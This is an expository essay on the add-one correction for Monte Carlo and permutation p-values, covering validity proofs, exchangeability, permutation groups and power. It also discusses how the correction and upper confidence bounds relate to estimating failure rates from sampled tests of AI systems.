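# The add-one correction for Monte Carlo p-values, applied to sampled tests of AI systems

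## Counting failures in a random sample of tests

The add-one correction is a small adjustment to p-values calculated by random simulation. A p-value is a number computed from data that is small when the data would be surprising under a stated hypothesis. One common way to get one is a permutation test. An analyst shuffles the data at random m times, counts the b shuffles whose result is at least as extreme as the real one, and reports (b+1)/(m+1) instead of the more obvious b/m. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces permutation tests to Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that the analyst would go through every possible shuffle, and the use of a random subset of shuffles to Meyer Dwass in 1957.

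People who test AI models do arithmetic that looks much like the Monte Carlo calculation. They run m trials and count the b failures. In each trial, the model answers one prompt, and a person or a program scores the answer as a failure or not. When b is zero, the raw proportion b/m is also zero, but hardly anyone believes that a model will never fail just because it passed a few hundred prompts. It is therefore tempting to add one to the numerator and the denominator, which gives (b + 1)/(m + 1).

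Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a written list of 3,000 and finds no failures. The tester could report at least three numbers.

| Number | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0/300 | What share of these 300 trials failed? |
| 0.33% | (0+1)/(300+1) | What is a deliberately high guess at how often the model fails? |
| 0.99% | 1 − 0.05^(1/300) | How often could the model fail before a clean run of 300 became rarer than one in twenty? |

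All three figures are calculated correctly from the same result, but they measure different things. A reader who uses one in place of another can go wrong, for instance by treating 0.33% as a safe ceiling when the 95% ceiling is three times as high.

### Failure rate, source and pool

The tester usually wants to know the failure rate θ, the probability that a trial drawn at random from a stated source ends in failure. If the model always fails on 30 of the 3,000 listed prompts and never on the others, the failure rate for a random prompt from the list is 1%.

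In the phrase "from a stated source", the source is the process or population of prompts that a claim is about, such as live use or a particular program that generates attacks. The pool is the finite written set from which the tester draws. If a bank wants to know how its support chatbot will behave next month, the source is whatever customers will type, and the pool might be 3,000 messages that the staff wrote. If the staff wrote only in English and a fifth of the customers write in Spanish, the failure rate could be 1% on the pool and 5% on the source, and drawing more prompts from the pool would not reveal the gap.

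The evaluation literature already makes this distinction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two quantities in *New Report*, which announced a longer publication on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader universe of similar ones. Evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean, though the choice changes the conclusions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates for the broader universe must also account for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark.

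Even with a fixed source, θ depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, how the tester tries to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate for the same model.

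### Estimates and upper bounds

The tester can't observe θ directly and so needs an estimator, a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from a sample. An estimator's bias is its average estimate over all possible samples minus the true value. In the pool with 30 bad prompts, samples of 300 contain 3 failures on average. The raw proportion therefore averages 3/300, the true 1%, so it is unbiased. The add-one formula averages 4/301, or about 1.33%, so it is biased upward by about a third of a percentage point.

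Lack of bias is less useful than it sounds, because it describes the average over many samples and the tester has only one. If the true harm rate is 1%, 300 independent trials will produce no failures about 4.9% of the time, and the unbiased estimate will then be zero. Kaur uses this calculation to choose the sample size. If a tester passes any model that shows no failures, the test needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

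An upper confidence bound is a limit computed from the sample that lies at or above the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated samples. Suppose 1,000 testers each run 300 independent trials against a model whose failure rate is 1%, and each computes a 95% upper bound. About 49 of them see no failures and report a bound of 0.99%, which is slightly too low. The rest see at least one failure and report bounds above 1%. So about 95% of the testers report a bound that holds, which is the only guarantee the method gives.

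Medical researchers have long used such bounds because small trials often record no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula behind the 0.99% figure and apply it to a cancer drug that was expected to cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If 7 patients receive an extra protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the rule of three: with no events in n people, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For 300 trials it gives 1%, very close to the exact figure. Both papers warn against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

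*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that the 95% probability applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and that the person who used it may no longer want to bet at those odds afterwards. It therefore doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.99% of the time. If the tester already knew that every earlier version of the model failed 5% of the time, 300 tests without a failure would probably look more like a lucky draw or a broken scorer than a failure rate below 0.99%.

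### Null hypotheses, p-values and permutation tests

A p-value is calculated under a null hypothesis, the claim that a test is designed to challenge. This is usually a claim of no effect or no difference, such as that a coin is fair. If the coin lands heads 9 times in 10 flips, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give 9 or more heads, which is 11/1024, or about 1.1%.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 common misreadings of p-values and related statistics. The first is that a p-value is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 1.1% was calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so it cannot also be the chance that the coin is fair. They add that the calculation depends on the analyst's other assumptions too. A small p-value might mean that the coin is unfair, or that someone kept flipping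 until the count looked unusual.

A p-value protects against false alarms only if it is valid. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*: when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. The coin test meets this definition at the 5% level. Eight heads give a p-value of about 5.5%, so only 9 or 10 heads give one below 5%, and a fair coin does that 1.1% of the time. Suppose instead that an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reports only the smallest p-value. If every null hypothesis is true, that p-value still falls at or below 5% about 64% of the time, so it is not valid, even if the analyst did each test carefully.

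With the coin, the null hypothesis gives the exact probability of every result. In most experiments it does not, and permutation tests can help. Say a gardener grows ten tomato plants, gives fertiliser to five of them, and measures their heights. The null hypothesis is that fertiliser makes no difference. If so, the labels "fertilised" and "unfertilised" could have gone to any of the plants, and the gardener can see what differences chance alone would produce by shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference in average height each time.

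There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten plants get the "fertilised" tag. If the five fertilised plants were also the five tallest, with no ties, the real arrangement gives the largest difference of all 252, and the p-value is 1/252, or 0.4%. With twenty plants in each group there are about 138 billion arrangements, so analysts draw a random selection instead of checking them all. If the gardener draws 100 random shuffles of the ten plants and 2 of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, the raw proportion is 2% and the add-one formula gives 3/101, or 2.97%. Only the add-one figure is guaranteed to be valid, because it counts the real arrangement along with the shuffled ones.

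### Independent and exchangeable draws

Both kinds of calculation depend on how the random draws are related. Draws are independent when the result of one does not change the chances for any other. Rolls of a die are independent, and so are draws from an urn if someone puts each ball back and mixes the balls before drawing again.

Exchangeability is a looser condition, requiring only that the joint distribution of the draws stay the same when they are reordered. Shafer and Vovk illustrate it with a person who writes each result on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and gives the bag to a friend. The friend can see all the values but not their original order. The results are exchangeable if the friend has no reason to think any order more likely than another.

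The simplest example of draws that are exchangeable but not independent is drawing all the balls from an urn without replacement. If the urn holds one red ball and nine white ones, every order is equally likely, so each draw has a 1 in 10 chance of being red. But the draws are not independent, because once the red ball is out, every later draw is certain to be white. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) name sampling without replacement as one of the two important special cases of exchangeability, along with independent draws from a single distribution.

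Exchangeable outcomes can also be positively dependent, so that one outcome makes another like it more likely. In an example adapted from Shafer and Vovk, someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it twice. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads (9% each), so the flips are exchangeable. But if the first flip is heads, the chance of heads on the second rises from 50% to 82%, because the first flip suggests that the person picked the coin that favors heads.

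The tester draws 300 prompts from the pool of 3,000 without replacement, so the trials are not independent. If 30 of the 3,000 prompts are bad, the first trial has a 1% chance of failing. If it fails, 29 bad prompts remain among 2,999, and the next trial's chance of failing drops to 0.97%. The 0.99% bound treats the trials as independent, which makes it very slightly too cautious as a bound on the share of bad prompts in the pool. If the tester ran the easy prompts first and the hard ones afterwards, the trials would not be exchangeable either, because later trials would be more likely to fail than earlier ones.

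Exchangeability is also the null hypothesis of a permutation test. If the fertiliser does nothing and the plants are otherwise alike, the ten heights are exchangeable, and the real arrangement of tags is statistically no different from a random shuffle.

### A rank and a rate

A p-value and a failure rate are both numbers between 0 and 1, and people usually hope to report a small one, but they measure different things. A failure rate of 0.33% means that about one prompt in 300 from the source will produce a failure. Running more trials helps the tester estimate that rate more precisely but does not change it. A p-value of 0.33% means that a particular set of data would be unusual if a particular hypothesis were true. In a trial of fertiliser on tomato plants, using ten times as many plants and finding the same difference in average height would very likely give a smaller p-value, even though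 the fertiliser worked no better.

Phipson and Smyth argue against b/m on the grounds that p-values should be evaluated directly as probabilities, "not treated as if they were unknown parameters to be estimated". A failure rate is an unknown parameter to be estimated, so their argument does not automatically apply to it.

A more basic obstacle to carrying the formula across is that a permutation test ranks an observed result among random draws, and the tester has no such result to rank. The gardener has one real difference and 100 shuffled ones, 101 in all, and the 3 in 3/101 counts the real difference plus the two shuffles that did at least as well. Ramdas and colleagues suggest thinking of the extra 1 this way, as the data in its original order. The tester has only 300 scored answers, and none of them is a real result with the others as its shuffles. The tester's b counts answers that broke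 a rule written in advance, not shuffles that matched or beat a number the experiment had produced, so there is no 301st item for the added 1 to represent. If 1/301 is a sensible thing to report about a model with no failures in 300 trials, the justification has to be something other than ranking.

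## Why adding one makes a Monte Carlo p-value valid

The gardener who drew 100 shuffles and found 2 that did at least as well as the real arrangement can report 3/101 as a valid p-value, but not 2/100. One proof averages over the exact p-value, which the gardener doesn't know. It takes a little calculus and also shows how far b/m is from being valid. A shorter proof only ranks the results.

### Averaging over the unknown tail probability

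Some share u of all possible shuffles would give a difference in height at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth treat this share, the tail probability, as the ideal p-value. A large experiment has too many possible shuffles to compute u, so the gardener draws m random shuffles and counts the number b that give a difference at least that large.

We assume for now that the test statistic (the number computed from each arrangement, here the difference in average height) varies continuously, so no two arrangements tie. The derivation then has four steps.

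1. Under the null hypothesis, u is uniform on (0,1), meaning that no value is more likely than another. If fertiliser does nothing, the real arrangement is just one more random arrangement. It has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% and a 20% chance of landing in the top 20%, and the same goes for any other percentage.
2. Given u, each random shuffle has probability u of doing at least as well as the real arrangement. The count b is therefore binomial, like the number of heads in m flips of a coin that lands heads with probability u. The probability of a particular b is C(m,b) u^b (1−u)^(m−b), where C(m,b) is the number of ways to choose b shuffles out of m.
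3. The gardener doesn't know u, so average that probability over all values of u from 0 to 1. The integral of u^b (1−u)^(m−b) is b!(m−b)!/(m+1)!, and multiplying by C(m,b) = m!/(b!(m−b)!) leaves 1/(m+1). This doesn't depend on b, so b is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other whole number up to m.
4. A small b is evidence against the null hypothesis, because it means that few shuffles matched the real result. The p-value is the probability of a count as small as the one observed or smaller. The values from 0 to b make up b+1 of the m+1 equally likely values, so P(B ≤ b) = (b+1)/(m+1), where B is the count before anyone has drawn the shuffles.

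The third step is surprising but easy to check with two shuffles. The chance that neither matches the real result is the average of (1−u)² over u, which is 1/3. The chance that exactly one does is the average of 2u(1−u), also 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the chance that both do. For any known u, some counts are much more likely than others, but the most likely count changes with u, and averaging over u makes every count equally likely.

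The fourth step changes the gardener's test statistic from a difference in height to the count b. The formula adds one because b can be zero. If b = 0, the formula gives 1/(m+1), which is exactly the probability of a zero count when the null hypothesis is true.

In March 2004, a user of the statistics software R asked on a mailing list what the convention was for the p-value when the observed result is more extreme than every simulated one. Someone had reported a p-value of 2.2e-16, which R usually shows when a number is too small to distinguish from zero, from only 2,000 simulations. Ripley (2004), in *Monte Carlo p-value (was "question")*, answered that the right value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of simulations, and that this is "a calculation, not a convention". For 2,000 simulations, that is about 0.0005, more than two trillion times the reported value.

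Real test statistics do have ties. The ten tomato plants have only 252 arrangements, so u moves in jumps of 1/252 and can't be perfectly uniform. It still falls at or below any α with probability at most α. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets the proof of validity as an exercise and supplies the lemma that covers this case: a binomial count with a higher success probability is less likely to be small. Since ties can only push u upward compared with a uniform variable, they push b upward too, and the add-one p-value with it. The p-value stays valid and becomes a little conservative, meaning larger than it needs to be. (Drawing the same shuffle more than once has a similar effect.)

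### Ranking the real result among the shuffles

The second proof uses ranks instead of an integral. Under the null hypothesis, the real result and the m shuffled ones are exchangeable, so the real result is equally likely to be in any of the m+1 positions when they are sorted from largest to smallest. If b shuffles did at least as well as the real result, it is in position b+1. The chance of ranking that high or higher is (b+1)/(m+1).

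With 19 shuffles, for example, the real result has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first by luck, so ranking first gives a p-value of 5%. The chapter *Simulation and permutation test P-values* extends the argument to ties. The formula counts every shuffle that ties with the real result as if it had ranked higher, which puts the real result last in its tied group. This can raise the p-value but never lower it.

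Researchers in some fields write the formula in terms of a rank. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, which is about methods for finding geographic clusters, gives the p-value as r/(1+R), where R is the number of simulated data sets and r is the rank of the real one. This is the add-one formula with r = b+1.

The ranking argument also requires a weaker assumption. It only needs the m+1 values to be exchangeable, while the binomial step in the first proof needs the shuffles to be independent given the data.

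Validity concerns only what happens when the null hypothesis is true, and in that case the real result belongs among the shuffled ones. The blog post *Biased, as it should be*, which favours the add-one formula, reports an objection from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso (2010) that if the null hypothesis is false, the real result comes from a different distribution than the shuffled ones and so should not be counted with them. The distributions do differ in that case, but this does not affect validity. When the null hypothesis is false, counting the real result raises the p-value by at most 1/(m+1). This makes the test slightly less likely to detect a real effect, which seems a minor drawback.

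Pesarin and Salmaso also object that all permutations are equally likely under the null hypothesis, so there is no reason to force the unshuffled one into the sample. But a full enumeration always includes the unshuffled arrangement, which is why its p-value can never be zero, and a test based on only a few shuffles shouldn't be able to give a p-value of zero either.

### The error rate of b/m

Under the null hypothesis, every count b from 0 to m is equally likely. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis when the raw proportion b/m is at most α rejects for every count from 0 to ⌊mα⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is ⌊mα⌋+1 of the m+1 possible counts, so the false-alarm rate is (⌊mα⌋+1)/(m+1). For α = 1% and m = 100, the analyst rejects when b is 0 or 1, and the false-alarm rate is 2/101, or 1.98%, almost double the intended 1%.

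The same count gives a rate of ⌊(m+1)α⌋/(m+1) for the add-one formula. The table shows both rates for an intended rate of 1%, assuming no ties.

| Shuffles (m) | False-alarm rate with b/m | False-alarm rate with (b+1)/(m+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.762% | 0% |
| 99 | 1.000% | 1.000% |
| 100 | 1.980% | 0.990% |
| 500 | 1.198% | 0.998% |
| 1,000 | 1.099% | 0.999% |

With 20 shuffles, the add-one test can never reject at the 1% level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/21. Twenty shuffles are too few to show that a result is a one-in-a-hundred event. The raw proportion still rejects whenever b = 0, which happens nearly 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

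Phipson and Smyth note that the false-alarm rate from using b/m as the p-value never drops below 1/(m+1), however strict a significance level the analyst chooses. With a single shuffle, b = 0 half the time under the null hypothesis, and the analyst would then report a p-value of zero. *Biased, as it should be* points out that the raw proportion makes the most extreme possible result more likely when the researcher runs fewer shuffles.

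The difference between 1.1% and 1% rarely matters for a single test with 1,000 shuffles, but it matters a great deal when someone runs thousands of tests and looks for the smallest p-values. Phipson and Smyth wrote for geneticists, who do this routinely, and their example has 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. If none of the genes has a real effect, each still has a 1 in 1,001 chance of producing b = 0, so about 30 genes will get a raw p-value of exactly zero.

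The usual corrections for multiple testing don't help here. A Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which for 30,000 genes turns 5% into roughly 0.00017%. A p-value of zero is below any such threshold, so the chance of a false alarm for each gene is about 600 times what the correction was supposed to allow. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) also warns that the excess is often small for one test with many permutations, but can be many times the intended rate after a Bonferroni correction.

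With the add-one formula, the smallest p-value a gene can get is 1/1,001, so no gene passes. That removes the 30 false discoveries but would also remove any true ones. The analyst would need at least 599,999 permutations to give any gene a chance of passing. The correction keeps a study from reporting more than its permutations can support, but it doesn't make up for having too few of them.

### An old formula and an argument about the word "unbiased"

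All of this was known before 2010. According to Phipson and Smyth, Dwass's 1957 paper on random permutations and a 1963 comment by George Barnard both contained expressions for the exact p-value. Barnard's comment was apparently the first to suggest Monte Carlo tests, in which the analyst simulates new data under the null hypothesis instead of shuffling the real data. Neither expression was practical to compute at the time, and Dwass's paper was hard for applied statisticians to read. By 1997 the simple form (b+1)/(m+1) was in textbooks, including *Bootstrap Methods and Their Application* by Davison and Hinkley.

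Other textbooks of the 1990s and 2000s recommended b/m. Phipson and Smyth blame this on the success of the bootstrap and related methods. A generation of statisticians learned from these methods to use resampling to estimate unknown quantities, so it was natural to treat the p-value as another unknown quantity and look for an unbiased estimator.

Geneticists debated the add-one formula in 2002 and 2003. North, Curtis and Sham (2002) defended it, arguing that it controls the false-alarm rate.

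Suppose a researcher runs a million tests, each with 500 random draws, and no test has a real effect. A valid method should produce, on average, at most 10,000 p-values at or below 0.01. b/m is at or below 0.01 when b is between 0 and 5, which covers 6 of the 501 equally likely counts, or an average of about 11,976 tests in a million. The add-one p-value is at or below 0.01 when b is between 0 and 4, which covers 5 of the 501 counts, or about 9,980 tests in a million.

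Broman and Caffo (2003) and, separately, Ewens (2003) replied that the unbiased estimate of the p-value is b/m, where m is the number of draws. North and colleagues conceded the point about bias but kept their claim about error rates.

The participants in this exchange were averaging over different things, and I think they all had the arithmetic right. Broman, Caffo and Ewens had in mind a single data set, whose tail probability u is fixed, so that only the random draws vary. Over many repetitions of the draws, b/m averages exactly u, while the add-one formula averages u + (1−u)/(m+1), a result that *Simulation and permutation test P-values* derives in two lines. If u is 1% and m is 500, the add-one formula averages about 1.2%, which overestimates the tail probability of this data set by about a fifth.

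North and colleagues were concerned with false alarms over many tests, where the data vary as well as the draws. The errors in b/m as an estimate of u average out for each data set, but they can still produce too many false alarms over all data sets. With 100 draws and a 1% level, a data set with u = 2% should not count as significant, but b/m will be 1% or less about 40% of the time. A data set with u = 0.5% should count as significant, and b/m will miss it only about 9% of the time. The range of u above 1% is also much wider than the range below it, so many more data sets can be wrongly counted as significant by chance than wrongly missed.

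Which formula to use therefore depends on the aim. An analyst who is trying to find u, perhaps to check a faster approximation, can use b/m and report a margin of error. An analyst who will reject the null hypothesis whenever the number is small enough needs the add-one formula. Most people who compute a p-value are doing the second thing, so North and colleagues had the better practical advice even though their critics had the better vocabulary. (A model's failure rate is a quantity to estimate, so for it the bias counts again.)

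### Luck in the draws

The add-one guarantee also applies to the average over data sets, not to each one individually. Suppose u is 6% for the data in hand, so a full enumeration would not reject at the 5% level. With 99 random shuffles, the add-one p-value will still be 5% or less about 28% of the time. If u is 4%, the add-one p-value will be above 5% about 36% of the time. Two analysts with the same data but different random seeds can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though the false-alarm rate is 5% over all the data sets that could arise under the null hypothesis.

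*Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) examines validity with the observations held fixed. In one of its settings, the randomness of the draws alone raises a planned 5% error rate by a factor of more than 1.5. The paper notes that this may surprise readers who have learned that such p-values control the error rate for any number of draws. The result is consistent with the derivation, in which the data vary too, but it means that "valid for any m" is a weaker assurance than it sounds to someone who has one data set and a small m.

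Drawing more shuffles solves this problem. As m grows, the p-value gets close to u, and analysts with different seeds will usually agree. However, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that drawing more shuffles does not always increase a test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

The reason is that b is a whole number. At the 5% level with 19 shuffles, the test rejects only if b = 0. With 20 shuffles it still rejects only if b = 0, because one extreme shuffle would give 2/21, or 9.5%. The twentieth shuffle can't help the test reject and might prevent it, since it is one more chance for b to rise above zero. The same is true of each added shuffle until m = 39, when b = 1 gives 2/40, exactly 5%, and the test can reject even with one extreme shuffle.

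For a data set with u = 1%, the test rejects about 83% of the time with 19 shuffles, only 68% with 38, and 94% with 39. A plot of power against m therefore has a sawtooth shape, with each sudden rise followed by a slow decline.

Earlier work had shown that the chance of rejection for one fixed data set need not increase with m. Cha and colleagues show that the saw-toothed pattern remains when power is averaged over all the data sets that a real effect might produce, and that it continues however large m gets. The only condition is that a shuffle must have some chance of being less extreme than the real result. They also simulated four common permutation tests, including a plain comparison of two means, with every m from 1 to 500 and 10,000 data sets for each, and the peaks appeared where the theory predicted.

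At the 10%, 5% and 1% levels, the peaks are exactly the values of m for which (m+1)α is a whole number. For the 5% level these are 19, 39, 59 and so on. The popular round numbers 100 and 1,000 are each one step past a peak. That step loses little power. By a bound that Cha and colleagues prove, going from 99 to 100 shuffles at the 5% level loses at most about 0.9 percentage points, and going from 999 to 1,000 loses at most 0.3. But there is no reason to accept even that loss, since 99 and 999 each require one fewer shuffle. Without ties, they also make the false-alarm rate equal the intended level instead of falling just below it.

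A test that draws random shuffles can have more power than one that checks all of them. In one worked example, Cha and colleagues compare 25 treated units, each with a 16% chance of success, with 25 untreated units that never succeed. The full test rejects only if there are at least five successes, so its power is 37.1%. With four successes, its p-value u is 5.49%, so it never rejects, but a random sample of shuffles sometimes makes b small enough to reject. For moderate m, this adds more power than random sampling loses at other success counts. With 15 units in each group, the random version always has less power than the full test. Four successes then give a u of 4.98%, which is so close to the 5% threshold that the random version's power settles only at about a million shuffles.

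Analysts still have reason to use more shuffles, because they make the p-value more stable and allow smaller values. Cha and colleagues recommend treating m as part of the definition of the test, fixing it in advance, and choosing it so that (m+1)α is a whole number. Someone who tries 99 shuffles, then 199, then 499, and reports the smallest p-value is running a different test from the one in the derivation, and adding one does not make that test valid.

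## What the permutations must satisfy

Adding one does not by itself make a permutation p-value valid. The data must also be exchangeable when the null hypothesis is true, and the analyst must draw the permutations by a suitable random rule. Meeting one of these requirements does not make up for failing the other. In a fertiliser experiment, for example, the p-value can be invalid because the groups of plants differed before treatment or because the analyst chose the set of shuffles badly.

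### Exchangeable data

An ordinary permutation test assumes only that the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Roach and Valdar (2018), in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, see this as a key source of the method's appeal but add that it has led people to use permutation tests where other methods may be more appropriate.

Suppose a gardener has twenty plants, ten on a sunny bench and ten in the shade. She fertilises eight of the sunny plants and two of the shaded ones because the sunny bench is nearer the tap. The fertiliser does nothing, but every sunny plant grows to 60 cm and every shaded plant to 40 cm, so the fertilised plants are 12 cm taller on average. If she shuffles all twenty labels, only about 1.2% of the possible arrangements give a difference at least that large. The p-value will therefore be close to 1.2%, and drawing more shuffles won't change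 that.

Shuffling labels only within each bench fixes this. Every shuffle then keeps eight labels in the sun and two in the shade, every difference is 12 cm, and the p-value is 1. *A fast non-parametric test of association for multiple traits* states that in an experiment with two factors, A and B, an exact test of A must shuffle only within the levels of B if B has an effect. Repeated measurements cause a similar problem. A gardener who measures ten leaves on each plant and shuffles the leaves as if they were separate plants wrongly treats related measurements as independent, which the textbook chapter *Group Comparisons* calls pseudoreplication.

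How the data were collected can make some shuffles impossible. In *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling*, Tenzer, Mandel and Zuk (2019) describe a 1913 study of the relation between disabled children's birth order and family size. A third child can't come from a family of two, so the two numbers will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose three children have birth orders 1, 2 and 3 and come from families with 1, 3 and 4 children, respectively. This pairing has the highest correlation of the six arrangements, so counting all six gives a p-value of 1/6. But only two of the six are possible, so the correct p-value is 1/2.

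When selection simply makes some pairs impossible, Tenzer and colleagues draw uniformly from the permutations that contain only possible pairs. More generally, they give each pair a weight w(x, y) that describes how likely it is to enter the sample, and draw each permutation with probability proportional to the product of its pairs' weights. If drawing from that distribution is too hard, the analyst can draw from an easier one and reweight the results. This stays valid as long as the count includes the real data, but it can perform very poorly if the two distributions are very different.

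### Why the permutations should form a group

Even with exchangeable data, the claim that the real result is one more random draw needs an argument. In a simulation from scratch, each data set is an independent draw from the null distribution. Jesse Hemerik and Jelle Goeman point out in *Exact testing with random permutations* that shuffled data sets, by contrast, all contain the same values. If one of the gardener's ten plants is two metres tall, that height appears in every shuffle. The shuffled data sets are therefore independent only given the ten heights.

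The real arrangement must therefore behave like one more draw from the arrangements of those ten heights. Hemerik and Goeman consider Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it does not show what guarantees this. Their own answer is that the permutations form a group, which means that the set has three properties:

- It contains the identity, the permutation that leaves everything in place.
- For every permutation in the set, it also contains the one that undoes it.
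- For any two permutations in the set, it also contains the result of doing one after the other.

If G is a group and g is any permutation in it, then Gg = G. Applying every permutation in G to any arrangement in the collection therefore gives the same collection, so you can't tell from the collection which arrangement was the real one. All 3,628,800 orderings of ten plants form a group, and so do the orderings that keep every plant on its own bench.

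Balanced permutations do not meet this requirement. With two groups of equal size, a balanced permutation swaps half of the treated plants for the same number of untreated ones, so each new group is an even mix of the two and any real effect should cancel out in the shuffled data. But Ramdas and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Southworth, Kim and Owen in which balanced permutations produced substantially too many false alarms, particularly at strict significance levels.

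For example, if four of eight plants are fertilised, there are 36 balanced regroupings, each with two fertilised and two unfertilised plants. If the fertilised group has a larger total height than all 36, the p-value is 1/37, or 2.7%, even with the real grouping in the count. The tallest balanced group contains the two tallest plants from each side, so the fertilised group beats it whenever its two shortest plants have a greater combined height than the two tallest unfertilised ones. Barring ties, at least 3 of the 70 ways to choose four plants satisfy this, whatever the heights. A useless fertiliser will therefore get a p-value of 2.7% at least 4.3% of the time. This happens because the balanced regroupings leave out other extreme groups, such as one that differs from the fertilised group by a single plant.

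Experiments that assign treatment at random are an exception. If the gardener had listed the acceptable arrangements and picked one by lottery, the real arrangement would be a random draw from that list, so the gardener could compare it with the rest whether or not the list corresponds to a group. Hemerik and Goeman call this a randomization test, and argue in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (2019) that statisticians should distinguish it from a permutation test, whose reasoning does need a group.

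### Three permutations of four observations

Ramdas and colleagues give an even smaller failure. Call the four observations A, B, C and D, and let the test statistic be the sum of the first two. The analyst uses three permutations:

- leave the order as it is (ABCD);
- swap the first with the third and the second with the fourth (CDAB);
- swap the first with the fourth and the second with the third (DCBA).

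Both swaps put C and D in the first two places, so both give the sum C + D. If A + B is larger, only the real arrangement counts and the p-value is 1/3. Otherwise all three count and the p-value is 1. When the four observations are independent draws from the same normal distribution, A + B is larger half the time, so the p-value is 1/3 half the time. A valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

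Including the identity was not enough, because the set is not a group. Doing one swap after the other gives BADC, which is missing. As a result, someone who saw the three arrangements in no particular order could work out which was real. If CDAB had been the real data, the same three permutations would have produced CDAB, ABCD and BADC. Only ABCD leads to the original three arrangements. Adding the missing permutation repairs the test. BADC ties with the real data, so the smallest p-value becomes 2/4, and it occurs half the time.

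### Draws that depend on each other

A test can also fail even when every permutation comes from the full group with equal probability. Analysts sometimes make simulations more precise with antithetic sampling, which pairs each random draw with an opposite one so that their errors partly cancel. The opposite of a permutation can be the same ordering read backwards.

In another example by Ramdas and colleagues, the test statistic is the sum of the first and last of n observations, and the analyst draws one random permutation and adds its reverse. Reversing an ordering swaps its first and last items but doesn't change their sum. The two shuffles therefore always give the same statistic, but the formula counts them separately, so the p-value is either 1/3 or 1. For independent normal observations, it is 1/3 with probability 1/2 − 1/(n(n−1)). With ten observations that is 48.9%, again well above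 a third.

### An extra random permutation

Hemerik and Goeman had already found a way to use a set of permutations that is not a group. Ramdas and colleagues extend it to any probability distribution q over permutations, including one that favours some over others. The procedure needs one extra draw, σ₀:

1. Draw σ₀ from q, independently of the data.
2. Undo σ₀ on the real data, to get a starting arrangement.
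3. Draw m more permutations independently from q, and apply each one to the starting arrangement.
4. Count the b results that are at least as extreme as the real one, and report (b+1)/(m+1).

Applying σ₀ to the starting arrangement gives back the real data. The real data and the m shuffles are therefore m+1 arrangements, each made by applying a permutation drawn from the same distribution to the same starting arrangement. Under the null hypothesis the data are exchangeable, so we can't tell from the starting arrangement which permutation was undone, and the real result is equally likely to have any rank.

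In the four-observation example, suppose the analyst picks σ₀ at random from the three permutations and then applies all three to the starting arrangement. If σ₀ is the identity, nothing changes. If it is either of the swaps, BADC appears among the comparisons and ties with the real data, so the p-value can't be below 2/3. The resulting p-value is valid, since it is 1/3 with probability 1/6, 2/3 with probability 1/3, and 1 with probability 1/2.

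Ramdas and colleagues prove that it is enough for σ₀ and the other m permutations to be exchangeable with one another; they don't have to be independent. A permutation, its reverse and a separately drawn σ₀ are not exchangeable.

The repair adds randomness, since the p-value now depends on σ₀ as well as on the other draws. The p-value is valid only on average over σ₀, so an analyst who redraws σ₀ until the p-value looks good has no guarantee. Averaging the p-value over every possible σ₀ removes the extra randomness, but the false-alarm rate can then be up to twice the intended level, so the analyst must double the average to keep the rate from exceeding that level.

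Most analysts can ignore σ₀. Kim and Kim (2026) explain in *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* that σ₀ is essential when draws are non-uniform but has no effect when every permutation is equally likely, because undoing one uniform shuffle and then applying another gives a uniform shuffle. It also has no effect when draws are uniform over any smaller group of permutations.

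Validity also does not guarantee good power. Cyclic shifts, which move every label the same number of places around a circle, form a group and give a valid test. But Kim and Kim show that for a difference in means, they do not reach the best possible power against small effects in large samples. Under these shifts, every plant is equally likely to get a fertiliser label, but neighbouring plants get the same label too often. The best power in that setting requires the chances of treatment for individual plants and for pairs to both approach those under a full random shuffle.

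When the data have a known structure, a restricted shuffle can have more power than a full one. Kim and Kim study a design with several strata, such as benches with different amounts of light. A full shuffle adds the differences between benches to the spread of the shuffled results, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Shuffling only within benches avoids this, so the test's power does not fall as the differences between benches grow.

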